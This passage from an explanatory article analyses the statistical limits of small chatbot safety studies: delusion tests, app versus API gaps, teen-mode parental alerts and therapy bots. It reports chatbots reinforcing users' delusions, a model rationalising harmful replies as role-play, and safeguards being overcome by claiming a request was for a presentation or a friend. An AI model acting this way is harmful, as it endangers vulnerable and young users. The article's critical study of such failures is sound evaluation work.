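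*Higher reasoning effort* made little difference. In GPT-5.4, high effort lowered the rate of delusional behaviour by 2.6 percentage points from 15.6%, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 5.5 points to an increase of 0.4. The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of about a third or with no benefit. Changes in the large Qwen model were similarly small and went in both directions.

In its written reasoning, Qwen often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play, which suggests one way that extra reasoning can fail to help. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to reasoning models partly because such models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its own tests. *DelusionEval* doesn't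 contradict those tests, because switching to a different reasoning model may help more than raising the effort of the same one. But a tester shouldn't assume that a slower, more expensive setting is safer.

The intervals account for the small number of people behind the excerpts. Moore and colleagues repeatedly drew a random set of people from the 18, allowing the same person to appear more than once, then did the same with each person's conversations and recalculated the difference between the models. The intervals are widest for rare harms. For the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite in helping with violence or self-harm, the interval runs from 0 to 10 points, and the comparison used only eight people's conversations.

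One pass through the main test, including the judge, cost between $34 and $228 for most of the models, so cost doesn't justify testing only the flagship model. The test results don't show what free or paying users would get, because small models don't correspond to free plans.

### The same model in the app and through the API

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the app changes a model's behaviour. It compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT with the API models that OpenAI offers so that developers can use the ChatGPT versions. Another language model, Kimi K2, played an open-minded and trusting user throughout. For each of 14 scenarios about conspiracies, mania, psychosis and speculative ideas, it had one 20-turn conversation with each model in ChatGPT and one through the API, or 56 conversations in total.

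For the app, research assistants with paid accounts copied every message by hand. They used temporary chats so that nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. Each instance scored from 1 to 3 points. The table shows the average number of points per turn, with standard errors in brackets:

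| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, with a difference of 5.3 points in harmful behaviour (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 9.2, based on the standard errors). GPT-5 scored slightly worse in the app, but the difference of 0.3 points is well within the range of chance. Its protective behaviour was also 1.8 points lower in the app, but the interval for that gap runs from about −0.2 to 3.9, so the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues report for GPT-5 is uncertain.

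A direct comparison supports the conclusion that the app affects GPT-4o and GPT-5 differently. The effect of the route on harmful behaviour differs by 5.6 points between the models, with an interval of about 1.4 to 9.8. A significant gap for GPT-4o and none for GPT-5 wouldn't be enough to show this. The intervals treat the conversations as separate samples, and pairing the 14 scenarios could make them more precise.

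OpenAI also appears to have made more progress when its models are tested through the API than in the app. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by 10.8 points through the API, about twice the 5.1-point fall that app users would have seen.

Some of the more striking ratios could change a lot with slightly different data. Kirgis and colleagues report that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, but that ratio comes from dividing 0.81 by 0.02. A few more referrals through the API would have made it much smaller. The absolute difference of 0.79 points has an interval from about 0.1 to 1.5.

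The researchers can't tell which part of the app caused the gap, because the system prompt, safety filters and further training could all differ. Routing some messages to another model is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o, since OpenAI had begun testing this in the app by late September 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it applied to GPT-4o through the API. If GPT-5 wrote some of the app's replies, the app's "GPT-4o" score would partly reflect that newer model.

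The gap also depended on the length of the conversation. At the start, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation much more through the API, but the two routes converged after about 15 turns, so a five-turn test would have exaggerated the average difference. By contrast, Nicholls and colleagues found that the gap in risk between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 grew over the first 50 turns. A comparison at a single length can therefore overstate or understate the gap.

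For GPT-5, the test date mattered even more than the route. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those from mid-August on the same 14 scenarios, using GPT-5 as the judge both times. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective. By October, protective behaviour was far more common. The API model's name had not changed, but OpenAI says it points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. The 3 October update may explain the reversal. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the test setup a less likely cause.

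## What small test studies can show

A handful of conversations can show that a chatbot can fail, what the failure looks like and what may have caused it. They can't show how often users encounter the failure, which of two similar chatbots is safer, whether a chatbot is improving, or that it is safe. The number of prompts is a poor guide to how much a study can show, because thousands of prompts may come from only a dozen accounts or 60 questions.

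### One missed warning

For the New York Times piece *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried*, Chen tested OpenAI's new mode for users aged 13 to 17. Posing as an exhausted student, he ended a message with a remark that could have referred to suicide. ChatGPT replied as if he wanted the exhaustion to end, and didn't suggest help. When he made a similar remark in a later message, it asked him directly whether he was thinking of taking his own life.

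Vanguardia's *Por qué conversar con “ChatGPT para adolescentes” hizo que me preocupara tanto*, a Spanish translation of the article, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesperson agreed that ChatGPT should have treated the remarks as potentially suicidal, but said the context might have made them look like complaints about burnout.

One exchange shows that ChatGPT for Teens can miss such a remark, but it gives almost no information about how often that happens. With one miss in two messages, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 1% to 99%. Even that interval assumes the messages were independent, although one followed the other in the same trial.

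A tester could check OpenAI's hypothesis by sending the same remark many times, sometimes after messages about exhaustion and sometimes after messages about something else. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT responded better the second time because Chen had raised the subject twice.

OpenAI created Chen's account, so the teen mode was probably switched on, but the company also knew a reporter was testing it.

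### Thousands of prompts and a dozen accounts

Chen compares his results with those of a much larger test, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The group's Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen mode launched on 18 August 2026 and half after.

One feature it tested was the parental alert. If a parent links their account to their child's, OpenAI can notify them when the child writes about suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI employees review each flagged conversation first, and the company aims to notify parents within an hour.

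The dedicated test of these alerts used only "more than a dozen" new accounts. Testers posed as four teenagers: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Each conversation lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour. The testers disclosed the danger explicitly every time, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI objected that a link between two accounts takes about three hours to become active. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* quotes its statement that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the link was active. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI told the institute about the delay only after the testing.

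The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours during the test and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, replied in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts were past the activation period and "still provided no notifications". Before testing, the institute had also confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

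The formula for tests with no failures also applies to alerts. If 12 of the accounts were set up correctly and independent of each other, 12 conversations without an alert would still be consistent with an alert rate of up to 22%. If only three were set up correctly, the limit would be 63%. The accounts also shared four personas. If the alert software reacts mainly to what the teenager writes, accounts with the same persona may all trigger an alert or all fail to, so 12 accounts could provide little more information than four. The limit would then be about 53%.

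But a few valid accounts are enough to reject a claim that alerts nearly always work. If OpenAI sent an alert in 90% of such conversations, a test of three independent accounts would produce no alerts only once in 1,000 tries. The institute's conclusion that alerts are unreliable in a crisis is therefore sound, provided that at least three or so accounts were active and no shared fault affected them. OpenAI told Engadget that a technical problem may also have delayed messages. An outage on the day of the test would be a real failure, but it could block alerts for every account at once, in which case the test would show little about other days.

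A larger sample wouldn't fix a set-up fault. If testers had used 1,200 accounts, all less than three hours after linking, and seen no alerts, the upper limit on the alert rate would be 0.25%. That figure would be precise, but it would apply only to the first three hours after linking. Similarly, conversations about eating disorders couldn't have triggered an alert before 10 September, about two weeks into the post-launch testing, because OpenAI hadn't yet switched those alerts on.

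Testers can guard against this with a *positive control*, a case in which the feature should certainly work. Here, they could have waited a day after linking and repeated a conversation that had already triggered an alert on another account. If no alert came, they would have known to check the set-up before testing anything else. They might also have anticipated the problem from Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, an even smaller study using one simulated teenager's account, which had already listed delayed enforcement among the controls' problems.

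The institute's test of age prediction also used many prompts but few accounts. OpenAI tries to detect teenagers who registered as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from "several" accounts registered to 19-year-olds. None of these accounts switched to the teen mode, even when the user claimed to be 13. This shows that detection can fail for at least a week, but the sample size for a detection rate is the number of accounts, not prompts.

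### Guessing at the cause

Common Sense Media did receive four alerts during its broader testing, all from accounts that testers had used for many conversations about mental health. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the two groups of accounts differed in several ways:

| | Dedicated alert test | Accounts that produced alerts |
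|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free | Paid |
| Earlier conversations | None | Many, on sensitive subjects |
| Time since linking | Under three hours for some | Probably days or weeks |
| Prompts that called for crisis resources | Up to an hour's worth per account | 541 on one account, 251 on another |
| Alerts | 0 | 4 |

Any of these differences could explain the result, and the larger number of prompts might be enough by itself. Four alerts in 792 prompts is about 0.5%. If 12 new accounts had each sent 20 such messages, each with a 0.5% chance of triggering an alert, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no alerts. This calculation is crude, because OpenAI may hold back repeat alerts, but it shows that history needn't have affected the result.

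The dates also fit the hypothesis poorly. One alert before the launch came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure. Another came from a test on 28 August, three days after post-launch testing began. Unless testers had used that account earlier, it had days of history by then, not weeks.

A better test would start with new accounts on the same plan, all linked for a week. Testers would first use half the accounts for ordinary conversations about homework and the other half for conversations about low mood. They would then have the same explicit conversation on every account. If the institute is right, alerts should be much more common on the accounts used to discuss low mood.

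### A failure rate from 60 prompts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) combines a search for failures with what looks like a measurement. The centre, a campaign group, wrote 20 prompts for each of three imaginary 13-year-olds: one with suicidal thoughts, one with an eating disorder and one interested in drugs and alcohol. Researchers first used the prompts in conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They then sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful.

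The conversations show that ChatGPT could give dangerous help to an account registered to a 13-year-old, and that saying the question was for a presentation or a friend could overcome a refusal. The centre also reports how many minutes passed before each harmful reply, from two to 72. These times depend largely on when the researchers reached each prompt on their list, so they don't measure how quickly ChatGPT's safeguards fail.

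The 53% rate of harmful replies is much less certain than 1,200 replies would suggest. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful replies through the API. Of the 720 replies to those prompts, 89% were harmful, while none of the 480 replies to the other 24 were. Repeating a prompt therefore mostly gave the same result. The counts imply a correlation of at least 0.74 between replies to the same prompt, so the 1,200 replies carry about as much information as 60 to 80 independent ones. The margin of error is therefore about 11 or 12 percentage points instead of three.

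Even the wider margin applies only to similar prompts written by the same people. The centre's researchers based some prompts on self-harm forums and earlier reports of harm, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but doesn't show how often teenagers send such messages. The prompts also range from an ordinary question about wound healing to outright requests for dangerous information.

The centre's results support the serious claim that ChatGPT's guardrails failed almost every time on many of the prompts. Imran Ahmed, the head of the centre, called the guardrails "completely ineffective" in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*. The results contradict this broader claim, because 24 prompts about dangerous subjects got no harmful reply in 20 attempts each.

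The figures can also change meaning when others repeat them. Zuromski and colleagues write that the centre used a fictional profile of a 13-year-old and got harmful content 44% of the time. But the 44% comes from 400 API replies to the 20 prompts about suicide and self-harm. The centre used the 13-year-old's account in separate conversations in the app, for which it doesn't give a comparable rate.

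In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful reply, compared with 36 through the API. The centre suggests that hidden instructions may make the app more compliant. But the app conversations also included earlier messages, and the researchers pushed back when ChatGPT refused, so the gap doesn't show that the app itself is less safe.

### Comparing chatbots with a few conversations each

A small study can sometimes support a comparison if the difference is very large. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 popular chatbots, of which 15 were companion apps and ten were general-purpose assistants. One researcher played three teenagers with each chatbot, using standard prompts. The teenagers were dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then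 rated the 75 conversations without being told which chatbot had produced them:

| Rating | General-purpose chatbots | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Recognised the need for further care | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |

Brewster and colleagues used a test that treats all 75 conversations as independent, though each chatbot supplied three of them. In the worst case, a chatbot's three conversations would always get the same rating, and the study would in effect compare ten general-purpose chatbots with 15 companion apps. About eight of the ten and three of the 15 would then have responded appropriately. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so the conclusion that the companion apps did worse on these scenarios is sound.

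The study can't rank individual chatbots, because a chatbot that responded appropriately in all three conversations could still fail in up to 63% of similar ones. The percentages also don't describe what teenagers usually encounter. The study gives every chatbot equal weight, even though the median general-purpose chatbot had about 152 million visits a month and the median companion app had 1.8 million.

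Brewster and colleagues also report that ratings were comparable across the three scenarios. With 25 conversations per scenario, a simple comparison of two scenarios would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more. The chatbots could have handled suicidal thoughts considerably worse than drug use without the study detecting it.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested each of ten bots with three fictional teenagers. Clark used a *convenience sample*, meaning bots chosen because they were easy to include. Such a study can show that some bots endorse a teenager's harmful plan, but the share that do depends heavily on which bots the researcher picked.

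Even the statistical tests can fail when there are fewer conversations. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (Sobowale and Humphrey, 2025) tested four therapy chatbots that members of the public had built on GPT-4o. In June 2024, each researcher played two people with depression in conversations with every chatbot, for a total of 16 conversations, four per chatbot. The researchers also scored the conversations, using a framework they had developed.

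The researchers found no differences between the chatbots on most parts of the framework. But one of their methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, could hardly have found any. It measures how consistently the differences between two chatbots point the same way. With four pairs of conversations, all four would do so by chance 12.5% of the time, so the exact version of the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

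The only significant difference was in privacy and harm, where the *t* statistic was infinite. This statistic divides the average difference by a measure of how much the differences vary. The variation was zero because one chatbot lost the same point in all four conversations, for not letting users decide how their data is used. The researchers had in effect recorded one fact about the product four times. The chatbot did tailor advertisements to what users wrote, but a single transcript is enough to show that, and the infinite statistic adds no further evidence.

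The study's most useful results are of this simpler kind. Two of the chatbots had "CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy) in their names, but the researchers saw no CBT techniques in any conversation with either one. That is a good reason to question the names, though eight conversations can't show that the chatbots never use CBT.

### A perfect score on a small test

In all 16 conversations, the chatbots responded to a remark suggesting suicidal thoughts by advising the user to contact another person. Sobowale and Humphrey conclude that "reliable deterministic outputs for safety are possible", meaning that a chatbot can be made to respond safely every time.

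Sixteen successful conversations are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if the conversations were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. For any one chatbot, with four conversations, it could be as high as 53%. All four chatbots also ran on the same model, and the test used only two personas.

The researchers usually made the suicidal remark at the end, so that it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. This was sensible for scoring the other criteria, but it meant that they rarely saw what the chatbots did next. The perfect score also didn't extend to a closely related remark. When the user instead described severe depression, the chatbots recommended professional help in only 11 of the 16 conversations.

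### Getting better or worse

Common Sense Media reports that some of ChatGPT's protections got worse with the teen mode. Before testing, three psychiatrists had decided that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for crisis resources. The share of replies to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after, but the change differed greatly between subjects:

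| Subject | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The overall figure could have risen if more of the prompts had been about substance use and fewer about depression. The share of replies offering any resource, including a professional, fell from 77% to 74%. With 201 prompts, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. It is much harder to attribute to chance the fall from 63% to 3% for depression, or the drop in follow-up questions, which appeared in almost every reply before the launch and in 13% afterwards.

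These larger changes are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies to the institute's prompts differed between July and September. They don't show that the teen mode was the cause, because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have updated the underlying model in the meantime. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped. If hotline referrals had fallen there too, the cause would probably have been something other than the teen mode.

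The Center for Countering Digital Hate writes that ChatGPT had not become safer on eating disorders since 2023. In an earlier study that year, 41% of prompts led to harmful replies, compared with 66% in 2025. These percentages are comparable only if both studies used equivalent prompts and scored the replies the same way.

### Selective reporting and knowing what to look for

Readers usually see only the tests that someone chose to publish. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with the chatbot Alder, which fails in 1% of conversations. About 18 of them will see at least one failure. If only those 18 publish their results, the average published failure rate will be about 5.5%, even though each person counted correctly.

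*Selective reporting* can also happen within a study. A tester who compares two equally safe chatbots on 20 unrelated criteria has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If the article mentions only that criterion, readers can't tell that it was one of 20. To its credit, Common Sense Media also published results that favoured ChatGPT, including an increase from 87% to 94% in replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

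*Stopping at the first failure* also exaggerates the failure rate. If Alder fails in 5% of conversations, a tester who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of conversations will get about 16% on average. The average is too high because early failures produce very high estimates, such as 50% after two conversations, and the low estimates from late failures don't fully offset them.

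A tester who wants to stop early can instead decide beforehand to stop at a set number of failures, such as three. If the third failure comes in the 41st conversation, the tester subtracts one from both numbers and estimates a failure rate of 2/40, or 5%. Over many tests, these estimates average out to the true rate, but any single estimate from three failures is rough.

Developers can make the opposite mistake by repeating a test until the chatbot passes. A chatbot that fails in 5% of conversations has a 60% chance of completing a ten-conversation test without a failure. If the test is run three times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 94%, even if nobody has improved the chatbot.

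*Testers who know the hypothesis* can influence both the conversation and the scoring. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate accepted ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing a conversation if they thought this could produce new harmful content. That is a good way to find failures, but a tester who expected ChatGPT to do well might have changed the subject. The Center's staff also labelled the replies. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, which catches careless mistakes but not bias from an expectation the researchers share.

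Raters' expectations about which chatbot will fail can most easily affect their ratings of borderline replies. Masking the raters, as Brewster and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a companion app that writes as a romantic partner is easy to recognise. It also doesn't address the expectations of the person who plays the user. The tester could use a fixed script, or hire people to play the users without telling them which chatbot is expected to fail.

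Financial and political interests can create similar expectations. The Los Angeles Times notes that Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on chatbots and that its report describes ChatGPT as failing tests tied to three of the law's requirements. The institute also receives some funding from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI, which disputes the findings, sells ChatGPT. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they make the raw results more important than anyone's summary.

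### What a small study should report

Other researchers can use a small study if it reports:

- whether the testers were searching for failures or following a plan, and when they decided to stop
- the exact number of accounts, personas, scenarios, conversations and replies, since "more than a dozen" is too vague to calculate a limit from
- how they chose the scenarios, and how many they tried and left out
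- the product, plan, model version, settings and dates, and how they confirmed that the feature they were testing was active
- who played the user, what that person knew, and how they responded to refusals
- the criteria, who applied them, whether the raters knew which chatbot they were scoring, and how often they disagreed
- the result of every run of every scenario, including good replies and conversations that ended early
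- who paid for the study and who could request changes before publication

Complete transcripts are the most valuable addition because others can rescore them with different criteria. The Center for Countering Digital Hate printed its prompts, so Stamatis and colleagues could rerun them on newer models. But printing prompts also exposes vulnerable readers to dangerous material and lets developers train on the test. A tester can avoid most of this by describing the prompts in general terms and sharing the full text only with researchers who ask.

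A usable summary of an invented study of Alder might read, "Two testers had 24 conversations with Alder's free app on 3 and 4 March, running 12 deliberately difficult scenarios twice each. Five conversations failed: both runs of two scenarios and one run of a third." Another team could then run those three scenarios 100 times each to see which fail consistently, or include all 12 in a larger test.
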